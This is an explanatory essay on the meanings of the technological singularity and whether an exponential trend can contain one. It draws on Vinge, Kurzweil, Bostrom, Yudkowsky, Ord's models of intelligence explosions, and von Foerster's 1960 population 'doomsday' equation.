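# Whether a smooth exponential trend can contain a technological singularity

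## The meanings of the singularity and the apparent conflict between them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances so far or so fast that human life changes fundamentally. The word first appeared in print in this sense in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized it in 1993, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045.

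People who expect a singularity tend to describe it in two ways. They call it the predictable result of exponential growth, and say anyone can estimate when it will come by extending a chart of past computer prices. They also call it a break in history, and say nobody living before the break can foresee what comes after it. Critics object that an exponential curve contains no break, so people who believe in the curve aren't justified in predicting one. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what "singularity" means, and writers have used the word in at least nine senses.

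### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period. Suppose that some measure of computing power starts at 1 and doubles every two years. After ten years it stands at 32, after twenty at 1,024, and after forty at a little over a million. In symbols,

$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting value and $T$ is the doubling time (here, two years). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, gave an equivalent description, growth at a rate proportional to the size already reached. His examples were scientific knowledge, which he had doubling every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, and the speed of computer processors, doubling about every 18 months.

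On ordinary axes such a curve hugs the bottom of the chart for a long while and then shoots up. A logarithmic scale removes that appearance. Equal distances up a logarithmic axis stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lie evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

$$\log x(t) = \log x_0 + \frac{\log 2}{T}\, t$$

which is the equation of a straight line, because time enters it only through multiplication by a constant. Each doubling lifts the line by the same amount. This is why exponential trends tempt forecasters: they can lay a ruler along the past points and read off a future value. The line has no gap and no corner, and the quantity stays finite at every date, however late.

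Exponential growth can also be slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) calculated that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years needs 20. Both are straight lines on a logarithmic chart, and only their slopes differ. In superexponential growth, which is faster, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Some superexponential curves reach infinity at a definite date, which is called finite-time blow-up, but an exponential curve never does.

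### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Ulam's 1958 text was a tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before. In the passage that Anders Sandberg quotes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Ulam remembered talking with him about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond it, human affairs as we know them could not continue. ("Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics, for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Nothing in the sentence shows whether von Neumann meant it technically.)

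The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He didn't use a growth curve in his argument or claim that the future beyond the explosion is unknowable.

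In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) combines both themes, using a smooth trend to date an event after which he expected existing models to fail. He predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware. After that event, he argued, smarter entities would drive progress and create still smarter ones on a still shorter time scale. He called the event a singularity because there "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he reported that science-fiction writers, whose work depends on extrapolation, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge believed that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect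 the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) moved the emphasis back to the trend. He defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so the returns grow exponentially.

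His date comes from a calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs with page references. Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation. Since a trillion is a billion times a thousand, a year's production will be at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is also his estimate of the combined capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy that much, and a year's production will equal a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil does not call the early 2030s a singularity because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough, but he does apply the term to the billionfold level of the mid-2040s.

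The price step from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings. Fitting them into twelve to fifteen years means one doubling every five or six months, compared with the eighteen months that Bostrom gave for processor speed in 1997. Kurzweil's projection is therefore steeper than a plain exponential. Sandberg shows that this is because Kurzweil adds a second feedback, in which success attracts more resources, so that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's choice of level also looks arbitrary as the mark of a particular event. As AI Impacts objects, it is unclear why adding computing power equal to all of humanity's every year would fail to transform the world while adding a billion times as much would succeed. The billionfold level might serve as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened.

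(Hardware is only part of Kurzweil's case. He accepts that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", and expects the reverse-engineering of the brain to supply the software by the end of the 2020s.)

According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on the risks of AI, researchers in AI alignment have largely dropped the term because people used it so inconsistently. Technology executives still use it. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity, and added that the transition was part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

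### Bostrom's three claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from a group of writers, including Bostrom, who distinguished three meanings of "singularity."

- **Verticality**: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: somebody creates an intellect far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.
- **Unpredictability**: past a certain date people today can foresee nothing, apart perhaps from what the laws of physics imply.

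Very fast technological progress need not involve superintelligence. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, able to assemble almost anything atom by atom, but without superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but human engineers would still need years to design complicated machines, and he did not think this would be a singularity. A world with superintelligence but no nanotechnology might well have one.

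Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, and Bostrom asked which of them belonged to the definition. If progress becomes extremely fast and superintelligence arrives, but people foresaw a fair amount of what follows, one could say either that the singularity didn't happen or that it happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom granted that the question is purely verbal, but he thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. He regretted that some had built unpredictability into the definition, because doing so discouraged them from thinking further.

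Bostrom (1997) had already given another reason the year before, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Black Goo*. He wrote that a singularity defined as a failure of prediction is relative to the person predicting. If he found a way to say something meaningful about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him by that definition, even if everybody saw explosive growth in computing power and feedback on ever shorter cycles. He proposed keeping "singularity" for the growth and the feedback, and calling the limit of foresight "the horizon".

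Vinge's replies to the 1998 comments, published in the same collection, partly clarify what he meant. He reduced his position to two propositions, that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible within a fairly short time and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He now treated verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He kept unpredictability in a milder form, since "less understandable" allows for degrees, unlike "opaque wall". He admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger version, but said that the moderate one had come to look more and more plausible to him. On this account, Bostrom's imagined case would count as a singularity, though a less strange one than Vinge expected, at least if some forms of progress in it remained hard for humans to follow.

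### Three schools whose strong claims collide

Nine years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, sorted the same material by its arguments into three schools of thought. He gave each school a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new inventions will arrive and when they will cross key thresholds such as the creation of AI.

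The core claim of Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that minds improved beyond the human level will make a future different in kind. In its strong form, the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can say what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart. Yudkowsky gives the example that a person would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

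The Intelligence Explosion is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core idea is a feedback loop in which minds use intelligence to increase intelligence. The strong claim compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. In this view, progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and quickly reaches superintelligence, though "not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway".

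Yudkowsky holds that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon, because the forecaster is trying to predict what a smarter-than-human mind will do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion, because progress should speed up once faster minds are doing the work, and the forecast will then be too low. Yudkowsky does not spell out how these two strong claims conflict with each other. The strong Intelligence Explosion holds that intelligence will surge upward until it meets physical limits, which is a prediction about events after superhuman intelligence arrives, and the strong Event Horizon rules out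 such predictions.

The logic is sound, but it depends heavily on the phrase "absolutely unpredictable". Vinge weakened this to "less understandable", and on that version a forecaster may know how much computing power the world will have in 2099 while knowing little about its uses. The conflict over speed is harder to resolve because the two schools make incompatible statements about the same quantity. The strong version of Accelerating Change already includes thresholds, and its advocates see nothing odd in a smooth curve crossing one.

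### What each meaning requires

Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature and observed that many writers, including Vinge, combine several. Others have counted more, including Danaylov (2012) in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*. The table compares Sandberg's nine meanings with four features that people commonly associate with the word. A discontinuity is a jump in a quantity or in its rate of growth. An infinite value is the result of finite-time blow-up. A threshold is a level above which a system behaves differently in kind, with or without a discontinuity there. A prediction horizon is a point beyond which a given observer can no longer forecast or understand events in some stated respect.

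| Meaning | Content | What the wording requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or superexponential growth of technology | None of the four |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | None of the four |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | A threshold, where the feedback begins to sustain itself |
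| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human minds | A threshold |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds defeat present-day forecasting | A prediction horizon |
| Phase transition | Society or intelligence shifts to a new form of organisation | A threshold; a jump is possible but not necessary |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis, after which the dynamics must differ | A threshold |
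| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and starts to slow | None of the four, though it does pick out one point on a smooth curve |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | An infinite value |

Only one of the nine meanings requires infinity, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find that one plausible. In a 1999 exchange that Sandberg describes, Kurzweil was ready to accept growth whose exponent grows exponentially, but he tentatively ruled out anything faster than that because he found infinite information so unlikely. Vinge denied meaning that anything becomes infinite, and conceded that the word's suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness. Sandberg complains that the name has led many people to assume a mathematical singularity and then dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

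No entry strictly requires a jump either, even though the definition that Thorstad attacks includes the phrase "discontinuity in human history". Following earlier work by Ammon Eden and colleagues, he splits any singularity hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity. He targets the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of machines. But he describes how far the growth must go as a level of intelligence. For defenders of the hypothesis, machines must become two or three orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, or as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Sustained growth could reach such a level without a jump. Thorstad's discontinuity is therefore a threshold in the sense used here, and any break would be in human affairs.

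Vinge's account of the word only partly fits this reading. In his slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave two analogies. The first, from mathematics, is a place where "some regularity property is lost", which need not involve infinity. (The graph of a number's absolute value, for example, is finite everywhere but has a corner at zero.) The second, from physics, is a place where the rules change profoundly and what comes after is intrinsically less knowable. The mathematical analogy doesn't fit an exponential, which loses no regularity anywhere, since there is no corner in the curve, its slope, or the slope of its slope. Vinge's 1998 wording works better. He described a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description, which can happen while the quantity the model once described keeps climbing.

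In his 1993 essay, Vinge compared the approaching singularity to the shock in a compressible flow, "as we accelerate through the critical speed", but he didn't develop the comparison. An aircraft can gain speed evenly as it passes the speed of sound, even though the air around it behaves differently above that speed and the pressure changes abruptly across the shock wave.

### Two forms of the puzzle

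One form of the puzzle concerns the shape of the curve. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the singularity is named after the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. The function here is the rate of progress, which Kurzweil claims follows an exponential trend. But an exponential does not break down. Any stretch of it looks like any other after rescaling, so the climb from 1 to 1,000 has the same shape as the climb from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Nothing on the curve distinguishes 2045, or the billionfold level from which Kurzweil derived that year, and a person living at any date would see modest growth behind and enormous growth ahead. It is therefore unclear how the curve could contain a singularity. Altman's 2026 remarks raise the same difficulty by themselves, since a world that is now in the singularity must once have been outside it.

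The other form of the conflict concerns knowledge, and would remain even if somebody found a special point on the curve. Vinge trusted the hardware curve enough to name a window of 25 years, but he also wrote of a future that diligent extrapolation could not reach. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the philosopher Max More noted that many people place this "wall" at a specific time, around 2035 in some estimates, but that the definition of a prediction horizon does not require one. This does not explain how a predictable trend could lead to something unpredictable. A forecaster who trusts the curve up to 2045 has no obvious reason to stop trusting it in 2046. Anyone who holds that nobody can know anything about 2046 has to explain why the curve still has a value for that year.

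## Exponential curves, curves that reach infinity, and jumps

An exponential curve has a value for every year, including 2046. Some other curves rise smoothly, without a gap or a corner, until a definite date when the formula stops giving a value. Mathematicians call that point a singularity, so a trend can be smooth right up to a singularity. Whether technology could follow such a curve depends on how the feedback driving its growth works.

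### Jumps, blow-ups and steep growth

A discontinuity can be a jump in a quantity or in its growth rate. A quantity that is 100 until midnight and 200 from midnight on has jumped, because it never takes the value 150. If a quantity instead grows at 2 percent a year until midnight and at 20 percent a year afterwards, its growth rate jumps. The quantity still passes through every value on its way up, but its graph has a corner at midnight.

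Finite-time blow-up works differently. The simplest example is

$$x(t) = \frac{1}{10 - t}$$

which equals 0.1 at time 0, 1 at time 9, 10 at time 9.9 and 1,000 at time 9.999. The quantity takes every value in between. At each moment before 10 the curve has a slope, the slope has a slope of its own, and so on without end, which is what mathematicians mean by "smooth". At time 10 the formula divides by zero. Nothing jumps on the way there, so smoothness alone doesn't exclude a mathematical singularity.

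Growth can also be extremely steep without doing either of these things. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every day reaches about 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹ after a year, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is still finite, and the next day brings one more doubling like all the others. (In practice a forecaster may be unable to tell steep growth from a jump. If the data come once a year, a tripling in one afternoon and a tripling spread over eleven months produce the same two points on the chart.)

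In Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, the physicist Richard Jones writes that for Kurzweil's exponential to reach infinity in a finite time, engineers who make a device 20 percent better every year would have to keep raising that percentage.

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that a literal singularity needs a doubling time that shrinks all the way to zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect this, and thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that world population did so for most of history, with its annual growth rate rising from 0.001 percent to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. This example contradicts Felten's claim about how rare superexponential growth is, but his requirement for a singularity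 still holds.

On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth bends upwards. An upward bend does not prove that the curve will reach infinity in a finite time. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that the line also bends upwards when a quantity moves from one exponential to a steeper one, with a straight stretch on either side of the bend. It adds that superexponential rises in financial markets are common and usually turn out to be bubbles.

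### The equations of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Between 1999 and 2003 the roboticist Hans Moravec corresponded with Vinge and Kurzweil about which equations, if any, would produce a singularity. Moravec's model has two quantities, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, $W$, and computing power, $V$. He supposed that $V = e^W$ because independent improvements multiply. For example, if a better circuit design doubles a chip's speed and a better material doubles it again, the chip becomes four times as fast.

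Suppose first that people do the research and add knowledge at a steady rate. With suitable units,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 1, \qquad W = t, \qquad V = e^{t}$$

and the result is ordinary exponential growth, as in Moore's law. Now suppose that computers do the research, and that they add knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, so that $dW/dt = V$. Since $V = e^W$, computing power grows at the rate $V$ times $dW/dt$, which gives

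$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V^2, \qquad V = -\frac{1}{t}$$

Here time is negative and increases toward zero. Computing power is 0.1 at time −10, 1 at time −1 and 10 at time −0.1, and it goes to infinity as time approaches zero. It doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Both curves are smooth. Moravec changed only who does the research, and the trend that had no special date acquired one.

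Kurzweil started from the more cautious assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so that improvements add instead of multiplying. If computers then supply new knowledge in proportion to their power, $W$ grows in proportion to itself, which is again an exponential. Feedback from computers to research is therefore not enough for a blow-up. The outcome also depends on how much speed each new piece of knowledge buys. Kurzweil's second feedback, the growth of resources, turns this into

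$$\frac{dW}{dt} = e^{t}\, W, \qquad W = e^{e^{t}}$$

up to constants. This double exponential equals about 2.7 at time 0, 15 at time 1, 1,600 at time 2, 530 million at time 3 and 5 × 10²³ at time 4. Its doubling time shrinks for ever but never reaches zero at any date, so the curve never blows up. (The two men also disagreed about whether existing trends would survive the arrival of machines that do research.)

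Between the exponential and Moravec's hyperbola lies a family of curves that shows how little separates growth with a final date from growth without one. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{(n+1)/n}, \qquad x(0) = 1$$

With $n = 1$ the exponent is 2, as in Moravec's second case. As $n$ increases, the exponent falls towards 1, which would be a plain exponential. To solve the equation, collect the terms in $x$ on one side and integrate:

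$$\int_1^x u^{-(n+1)/n}\, du = t \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\left(1 - x^{-1/n}\right) = t \quad\Rightarrow\quad x(t) = \left(\frac{n}{n-t}\right)^{n}$$

The denominator reaches zero at $t = n$, so every curve in the family reaches infinity at a finite time, however large $n$ is. With $n = 100$, the exponent is 1.01 and the curve reaches infinity at $t = 100$. The table compares this curve with $e^t$, which has the same starting value and the same initial growth rate.

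| Time | Exponential $e^t$ | Blow-up curve, $n = 100$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.732 | 0.5% above |
| 5 | 148 | 169 | 14% above |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 240 million times larger |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | no finite value | |

If the quantity begins by doubling every two years, one unit of time is about 2.9 years. Time 5 then comes after 14 years and about seven doublings, and the curve reaches infinity almost 290 years from the start. A forecaster with those 14 years of data could not predict this. They don't know the true starting rate, so they would choose the exponential that fits best, and one with a slightly higher rate stays within 2 percent of the blow-up curve over the whole period, a discrepancy smaller than the error in most measurements of technology.

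Longer records help distinguish these curves. In *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) examined six historical trends in the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a plain exponential in all six cases. More often than not, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date also fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential, which never reaches infinity. The rejection is stronger evidence than this second finding, because "more often than not" among six overlapping histories is weak grounds for choosing between the two curves. Rejecting a plain exponential also leaves open the possibility that the trends were shifting from a slower exponential to a faster one.

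Fitting a hyperbola to a short record can produce a date for reaching infinity that the data don't support. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a half-serious exercise, fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress. In a joint fit of all five, the best date was always the latest the search allowed, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the distant future is nearly a straight line, and straight lines fit noisy data well. Fitted separately, four of the measures, including test scores and computation per dollar, gave no date. The paper's predicted date, a Tuesday in 2034, comes entirely from the fifth measure, a count of research papers about "emergent" behaviour.

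### The time around the feedback loop

If data can't settle which curve technology is on, the mechanism might. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, asked what kind of feedback can produce a blow-up when AI systems help to build their successors. He writes $A$ for some measure of an AI system's capability and supposes that it grows at a rate $f(A)$, which depends only on the level already reached. Gaining a small amount $dA$ then takes a time of $dA/f(A)$. Adding up these times over the whole climb from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity gives

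$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If the total is finite, the curve reaches infinity at $t^*$. For $f(A) = A^{1.01}$ and a starting level of 1, the total is 100, which is the date in the table above. For $f(A) = A$, the total is infinite because an exponential never reaches infinity in finite time.

Economists usually take $f$ to be a power of $A$, and any exponent above 1 then makes $A$ reach infinity in finite time. Ord points out that this leaves out an intermediate case. If $f(A) = A \log A$, $A$ grows as a double exponential, which outruns every exponential but stays finite at all times. Suppose that capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which also stays finite at all times, though someone used to the economists' equation would conclude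 that it was going to reach infinity in finite time.

In equations of this kind the intermediate zone is narrow, but it becomes much wider once the model accounts for feedback happening in steps. An AI system has to design, build or train its successor before the successor can do anything, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. With time measured in years and a starting value of 1, the equation $dA/dt = A^2$ reaches infinity after one year. If each system instead takes a full year to add $A^2$ to its own capability, the values at the end of successive years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is spectacular, but capability remains finite at every date for any choice of $f$, because only finitely many steps have taken place and each has added a finite amount. The continuous equation reaches infinity only because every gain, however small, immediately starts producing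 further gains.

A blow-up requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. In an example from 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined artificial researchers who keep Moore's law going and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast and finish the second in one year, the third in six months and the fourth in three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

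The total time stays finite only if the generations shorten quickly enough. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, although slowly. A million generations take a little over 14 years. Moravec found that Solomonoff's argument works even if machines do not double in speed each generation. It works if the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast.

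Ord combines these points in a theorem. Growth in steps reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability rises without bound. A loop with generation times of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on never reaches infinity at any date, even if it multiplies capability by $2^A$ each time round. If the generation times shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, the loop does reach infinity, even if the *n*th time round adds only $1/n$ to capability.

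This also makes Felten's requirement more precise. If a system squares its capability once a year, its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but its capability never becomes infinite in a finite time because each squaring still takes a year. A falling doubling time therefore means that growth is superexponential, but not necessarily that it reaches infinity in a finite time.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops that improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Training a better model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but without changes to the underlying model the gains would probably soon run out.

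If the generation time has a floor, he expects progress to pass through four phases. It starts as an exponential at the speed of human research, then becomes superexponential while automation shortens the loop. When the loop can get no shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and finally it levels off. On a logarithmic chart, the first three phases would look like the two straight stretches and the bend that Foresight Institute described.

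The argument against a literal infinity is strong, because it assumes only that every improvement takes some minimum time. It is much less reassuring about speed, since a minimum of one day would rule out little besides the infinity itself. Ord stresses that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. No one can check in advance which kind of growth is under way, because whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends on the whole curve, including the part not yet observed. Growth that is slow over the observed range could speed up later, or the reverse.

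### A blow-up date that has passed

World population followed a blow-up curve closely enough for three scientists to publish the date of its infinity. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in the journal *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that it might do the opposite to people, who can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population becomes better at keeping its members alive. They let population grow at a rate proportional to some power of its size and fitted the result to 24 estimates covering almost two thousand years. The best power was very close to 2, as in Moravec's equation. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates the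 formula they obtained:

$$N(t) = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

0.87 of a year falls in mid-November. The exact day was a joke, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

As in Moravec's model, the doubling time is about half the time remaining. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The formula puts population at 2.8 billion at the start of 1960, 5.6 billion in 1994, 6.9 billion in 2000, 17 billion in 2016 and about 205 billion in January 2026. November 13, 2026 has passed, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end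 on November 13, 2026*, puts the world population at around 8.3 billion.

Writers disagree about when population diverged from the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the divergence within a few years of 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the evident divergence to the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), chooses 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still above the curve in 1994.

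Separating the growth rate from the size of the population resolves much of the disagreement. The formula requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but according to Shendruk the actual rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The population in 1960 was roughly 3 billion, about 7 or 8 percent more than the formula gives. Because the population started above the curve, it took about three decades of slower growth for the two to meet. A forecaster who tracked only the total would therefore have thought the prediction was holding for thirty years after the growth rate had stopped rising.

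In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko tracks population growth in a better way, by plotting one divided by population. If population follows a hyperbola, this value falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity. With newer data, he found that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700, after a long period of slower growth, and that this hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030. He dates the departure from this hyperbola to after 2000, but the hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when the world had about 6.1 billion, so the departure must have begun earlier.

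Yakovenko's curve for world population peaks smoothly at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of reaching infinity. That peak already looks too low, although he used World Bank counts, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' counts.

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed model of a system that adapts. Von Foerster also wanted people to limit population themselves before the planet's limits forced them to. Similarly, theorists of the technological singularity typically expect their equations to stop matching reality before the predicted date of infinite capability. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field believes capability will really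 become infinite at a finite date.

(There is a harmless exception. Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If the share of tasks a machine gets wrong falls steadily from 10 percent to zero, the average number of tasks between errors rises from 10 to infinity. As Ord notes, the machine has then become perfectly reliable at those tasks, and may still be worse than a person at others.)

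A blow-up date sets a limit on how long a model can hold. Physicists have long treated infinities as signs of where a model stops applying. Jones describes a theory of polymers, long chain molecules, that treats each one as a thread that wiggles at every scale, however small. The theory yields infinities because it includes wiggles smaller than an atom, which real polymers don't have. At that scale, a different description is needed. Nagy and colleagues interpret hyperbolic trends in technology the same way. They think the dynamics must change fundamentally before the blow-up date, and they connect this with Vinge's wall across the future, since nobody can extend the model past that date.

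The population equation shows one way this can happen. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola from a more general equation by assuming that population size has only a small effect on growth per person. As the singular date approaches, the population becomes so large that this effect is no longer small, so the derivation stops being valid before the curve reaches infinity.

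Nagy and colleagues are right that the model has to fail, but the mathematics sets only the latest possible date for the failure. It doesn't determine how early or how dramatic the failure will be. Population growth rates began to fall about sixty years before that date because, as Cohen told Gibbs, people chose to have fewer children. The population itself kept rising smoothly throughout.

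## The argument that no point on an exponential is special

Unlike a hyperbola, an exponential has no special date built into it. In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly used this fact to argue against the singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he published on The Technium as part of a book he was writing online. He reposted it in 2026 because many people still thought they were living through a singularity, which he calls "an ongoing illusion".

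### Kelly's argument

Kelly has several complaints about Kurzweil, including that superintelligence might not bring immortality. His argument about the curve has four premises:

1. An exponential has the same shape everywhere.
2. On an ordinary chart it therefore seems to shoot up vertically near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge happens to be.
3. People draw their charts up to their own time, so the vertical part always seems to be happening about now.
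4. Growth has been exponential since the beginning of the cosmos, so people at any date would have seen a singularity just ahead of them.

He concludes that the singularity is "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". He expects that charts in the year 3006 will still show one approaching.

The first premise takes one line to prove. For any growth rate $k$ and any delay $s$,

$$e^{k(t+s)} = e^{ks} \cdot e^{kt}$$

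The left side is the height of the curve $s$ years later. The right side is its present height multiplied by $e^{ks}$, a number that doesn't depend on $t$. If computing power doubles every two years, a chart of years 20 to 40 is identical to a chart of years 0 to 20, except that every number on the vertical axis is 1,024 times as large.

This self-similarity is limited, because an exponential has a scale in time, its doubling time. The blogger amitp (2005), who had raised the same problem a few months before Kelly, called exponentials "scale-free", and Keith Duggar corrected this in the comments. The curve 1/x is scale-free, because stretching its horizontal axis only multiplies its height by a constant. Somebody living on an exponential can therefore measure how fast it is growing, but can't tell from its shape how far along they are.

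### The knee of the curve

An exponential has no bend where slow growth turns fast, though Kurzweil often refers to one as the "knee". In a sentence amitp quotes from his book, Kurzweil writes that growth beyond the knee becomes "explosive and profoundly transformative". If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years, its curve seems to leave the bottom of a chart at roughly a tenth of the chart's height, so the apparent knee moves when the vertical scale changes.

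| Last year on the chart | Value in that year | Apparent knee | Height in year 20, as a share of the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | Year 13.4 | 100% |
| 40 | about 1 million | Year 33.4 | 0.1% |
| 60 | about 1 billion | Year 53.4 | 0.0001% |

On each chart, the knee comes 6.6 years before the right edge. Year 20 is at the top of a steep climb on the shortest chart, but the curve there is almost flat on the other two. Philip Winston drew a similar series of charts, which Kelly added to his essay. Each time Winston extended the curve by ten years, the part that had looked vertical dropped to the bottom of the chart. The investor Steve Jurvetson, quoted by amitp, predicted that if the chart is redrawn in five years, the knee will have moved forward by five years.

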